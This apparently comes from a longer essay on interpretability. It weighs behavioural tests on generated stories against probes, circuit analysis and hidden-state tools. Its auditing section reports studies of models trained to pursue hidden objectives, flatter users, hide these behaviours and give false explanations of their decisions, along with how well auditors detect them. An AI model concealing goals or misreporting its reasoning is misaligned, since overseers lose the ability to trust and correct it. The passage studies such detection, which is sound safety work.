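The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Yet it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, and a few detours were often enough to make it propose impossible turns. A test based on the model's predictions revealed this weakness, but the probe did not, even though it read the location from the hidden states with 91% accuracy.

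Two models trained on the board game Othello did about equally well on the next-move and probe tests, but only the one trained on synthetic games did well on the new tests. The model trained on championship games failed to group together most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Benzon compared ChatGPT's story grammar to the board that an Othello model seemed to have learned, because both restrict what can come next. The comparison is reasonable, but plausible next events are no better evidence that ChatGPT has learned a story grammar than legal next moves are that an Othello model has learned the board.

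An investigator could adapt the tests to stories with three openings:

- **A:** Mara tells Elias that the oil is low. A storm begins.
- **B:** A storm begins. Mara tells Elias that the oil is low.
- **C:** Mara tells the baker that the oil is low. A storm begins.

A and B leave the characters in the same situation, so their continuations should be similar. In C, Elias doesn't know about the oil and shouldn't fetch more until he finds out. The difference may not appear in the next sentence, so the continuations have to be long enough for him to need the oil.

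Showing that two openings have similar effects takes more stories than showing that they differ. If the lamp fails about half the time after both A and B, 100 continuations of each opening give a margin of error of 14 percentage points on the difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 continuations of each. The investigator should also compare other outcomes, such as whether Elias asks for help, because the lamp could fail equally often after both openings for different reasons.

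A bigger difficulty is that Vafa and colleagues' tests, as they acknowledge, need a world with known rules and a finite number of states, and fiction has neither. A reader has to judge whether two openings amount to the same situation. A good writer might also treat A and B differently because the last thing mentioned tends to seem important, so a difference between them is not always an error.

A difference between A and C is easier to interpret. If Elias fetches oil much more often after A, any proposed mechanism must use information about who received the news. The model might store the fact that Elias knows, or it might look up the sentence about Mara when Elias needs the oil, and the continuations could be the same either way.

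### The olive-pitter

In his write-up of the twenty stories, Benzon argues that behavioural and mechanistic work need each other. He borrows an example from Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*, in which a contraption in an antique shop makes no sense until we learn that it removes the stones from olives. Then we see that its metal ring holds the olive and its lever lowers an X-shaped blade. Benzon says that someone with a feel for mechanisms could describe how all the parts move and still not know what the device is for.

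Pinker adds that the blade explains the X-shaped cut in canned olives. The cut is a trace of the mechanism, and Benzon hoped that stories would carry similar traces. But a straight blade that cut each olive twice would leave the same mark.

The research on rhyme supports Benzon's main point. Researchers looked for "rabbit" at the line break because they knew that couplets rhyme. Without some account of what a model does, researchers have little to guide a search through its hidden states.

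In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe one of the model's hidden states in words and another copy to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

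The descriptions were useful, but the researchers knew where to look because of the odd behaviour. The descriptions can also include false details about the text. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of the published case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still has to be checked, and the hidden states provide one way to do that.

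Another difference is that someone designed each part of the olive-pitter for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the parts of ChatGPT. Benzon acknowledges this and sees it as a further reason to study the texts. But it also means that a part of the network may have no single purpose to discover.

In January 2023, when he still used the term "story grammar", Benzon had gone further and argued that we would never understand a story grammar at the level of the neural network, any more than we could understand a word processor from its machine instructions. Even if the network became completely transparent, he argued, it would contain too much detail to read. He appealed to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system: what it computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out.

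A list of numbers isn't an explanation, but people work out what software does from its machine instructions by grouping them into larger units, and mechanistic researchers do something similar. The account of how Llama 3 70B tracks what the characters Bob and Carla believe describes labels and lookups, and the best evidence for it came from replacing hidden states. Researchers can therefore use evidence from the network to understand at least one small part of how a model handles stories, though nobody has yet done this for a whole plot.

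Stories are good evidence of what a system does, which is Marr's first level, but weaker evidence of the representations and steps it uses, which belong to his second level. The two programs that write about Elias's lamp are the same at the first level and differ at the second. Benzon's hierarchy of probabilities is a claim about the second level.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Mechanistic explanations can be underdetermined too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

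The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every circuit, meaning any part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

A circuit that can perform the task on its own isn't necessarily the one the network relies on, so the researchers also tried a stricter approach. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. The researchers found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

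In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not solve the problem. The experiments used toy networks, and the results may not carry over to large language models, whose circuits nobody can list in full. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

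How much this matters depends on the claim. If someone only wants to predict or control a model's output, several explanations may work equally well. A narrow causal claim also holds no matter how many circuits fit the model. For example, replacing the hidden state at the line break in Gemma 3 27B can change the rhyme. It is much harder to defend the claim that a model writes stories by one particular algorithm, whether the evidence comes from stories or from hidden states.

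Mechanistic work also takes a lot of compute, even for researchers who have access to the weights. For example, the tool that describes hidden states requires training two more copies of the model, one of them cut off partway through its layers.

### Auditors with and without access to the inside

Several studies have measured how much access to internals helps. Most train a model to have a hidden rule or habit, then ask auditors (people or AI agents) to find it.

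In the best-known contest, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model trained to behave in ways it had learned that automatic raters favour. Three teams discovered this objective using hidden states, prompts and training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, according to a summary by the United Nations University. Because that team lacked both the hidden states and the training data, we can't tell which kind of access made the difference. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that when AI agents later played the same game, both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

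In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to admit it. They then compared tools for finding these behaviours. The best tool did not need access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings and had the model under investigation continue them as plain text. Tools that read or changed hidden states raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but made the auditor slightly worse on average with models trained more robustly against confessing.

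In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and predicted others.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) studied models that predict how stroke patients will fare, not language models. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, wrote a formula to reproduce each model's predictions. For two neural networks, it did so with and without access to the weights.

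| Study | Measure | Best result without internals | Best result with internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hidden behaviour identified | 58.0% (35.5% with chat alone) | below 51.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues, correct explanations | Decisions predicted | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues, no explanations | Decisions predicted | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues, false explanations | Decisions predicted | 78.5% | 78.7% |
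| Liu and Yang, two networks | Fit of the formula (*R*²) | 0.947 | 0.951 |

In the last two conditions of the *Pando* study, a simple program got the best result without access to the model's internals. It assumed that the hidden rule was a decision tree, a short series of questions about the input. An AI auditor that saw only the ten decisions, and did not make this assumption, scored 75.0% in both conditions. Knowing what kind of rule to look for raised the score almost as much as access to the internals did when the explanations were false, but less than half as much when there were no explanations. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how ChatGPT writes stories.

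The internal method that helped in *Pando* measured how strongly each part of the input affected the decision. Most other tools, including those that break hidden states into features, added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *Y* is the model's decision on a new input *X*, *W* is the tool's output, *D* is the set of decisions already seen, and *V* is the model's explanation. *I* is the information the tool provides about the new decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the examples and the explanation already reveal the rule, the tool can't improve the predictions.

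The other comparisons are also mixed. In *Would this change your answer?*, three tools that read hidden states did not help an AI agent predict how edits to a prompt would change a response. The tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of hidden states helped agents find the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, even without access to its training data. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors without internal tools found some planted biases much more easily than others, and did best when the bias was mentioned in the model's written reasoning.

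None of these contests shows that outputs are enough to explain how a model works. Most ask auditors what a model does or will do, which outputs can reveal in principle. Predicting a model's output is different from explaining how the model produces it. The formula for a stroke model, for example, can closely predict the network's output without going through any of the network's steps.

### The least evidence for each claim

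The four claims about Elias and his lamp therefore need different evidence. Stories contribute something to each, but are enough only for the first.

| Claim | What stories can contribute | The least evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity: the model tends to write about Elias and the failing lamp | All the evidence | Independent stories from separate sessions, a known model version and settings, a sorting rule chosen beforehand and a margin of error |
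| Origin: certain training texts or preferences caused the habit | Stories from successive checkpoints can show when the habit appeared | For a training stage, checkpoints from before and after it; for particular texts, retraining without them and a control run without other texts |
| Information: the hidden states indicate early on that the lamp will fail | A minimum for how much information about the opening the model must use | A probe that works on new stories and beats both a control task and a strong predictor that sees only the text |
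| Mechanism: a particular part of the computation makes the lamp fail | Evidence against mechanisms that predict different stories | A change to that part alone that changes the ending as predicted, when a comparable change elsewhere does not; for a plan, also evidence that it shapes the text before the ending |
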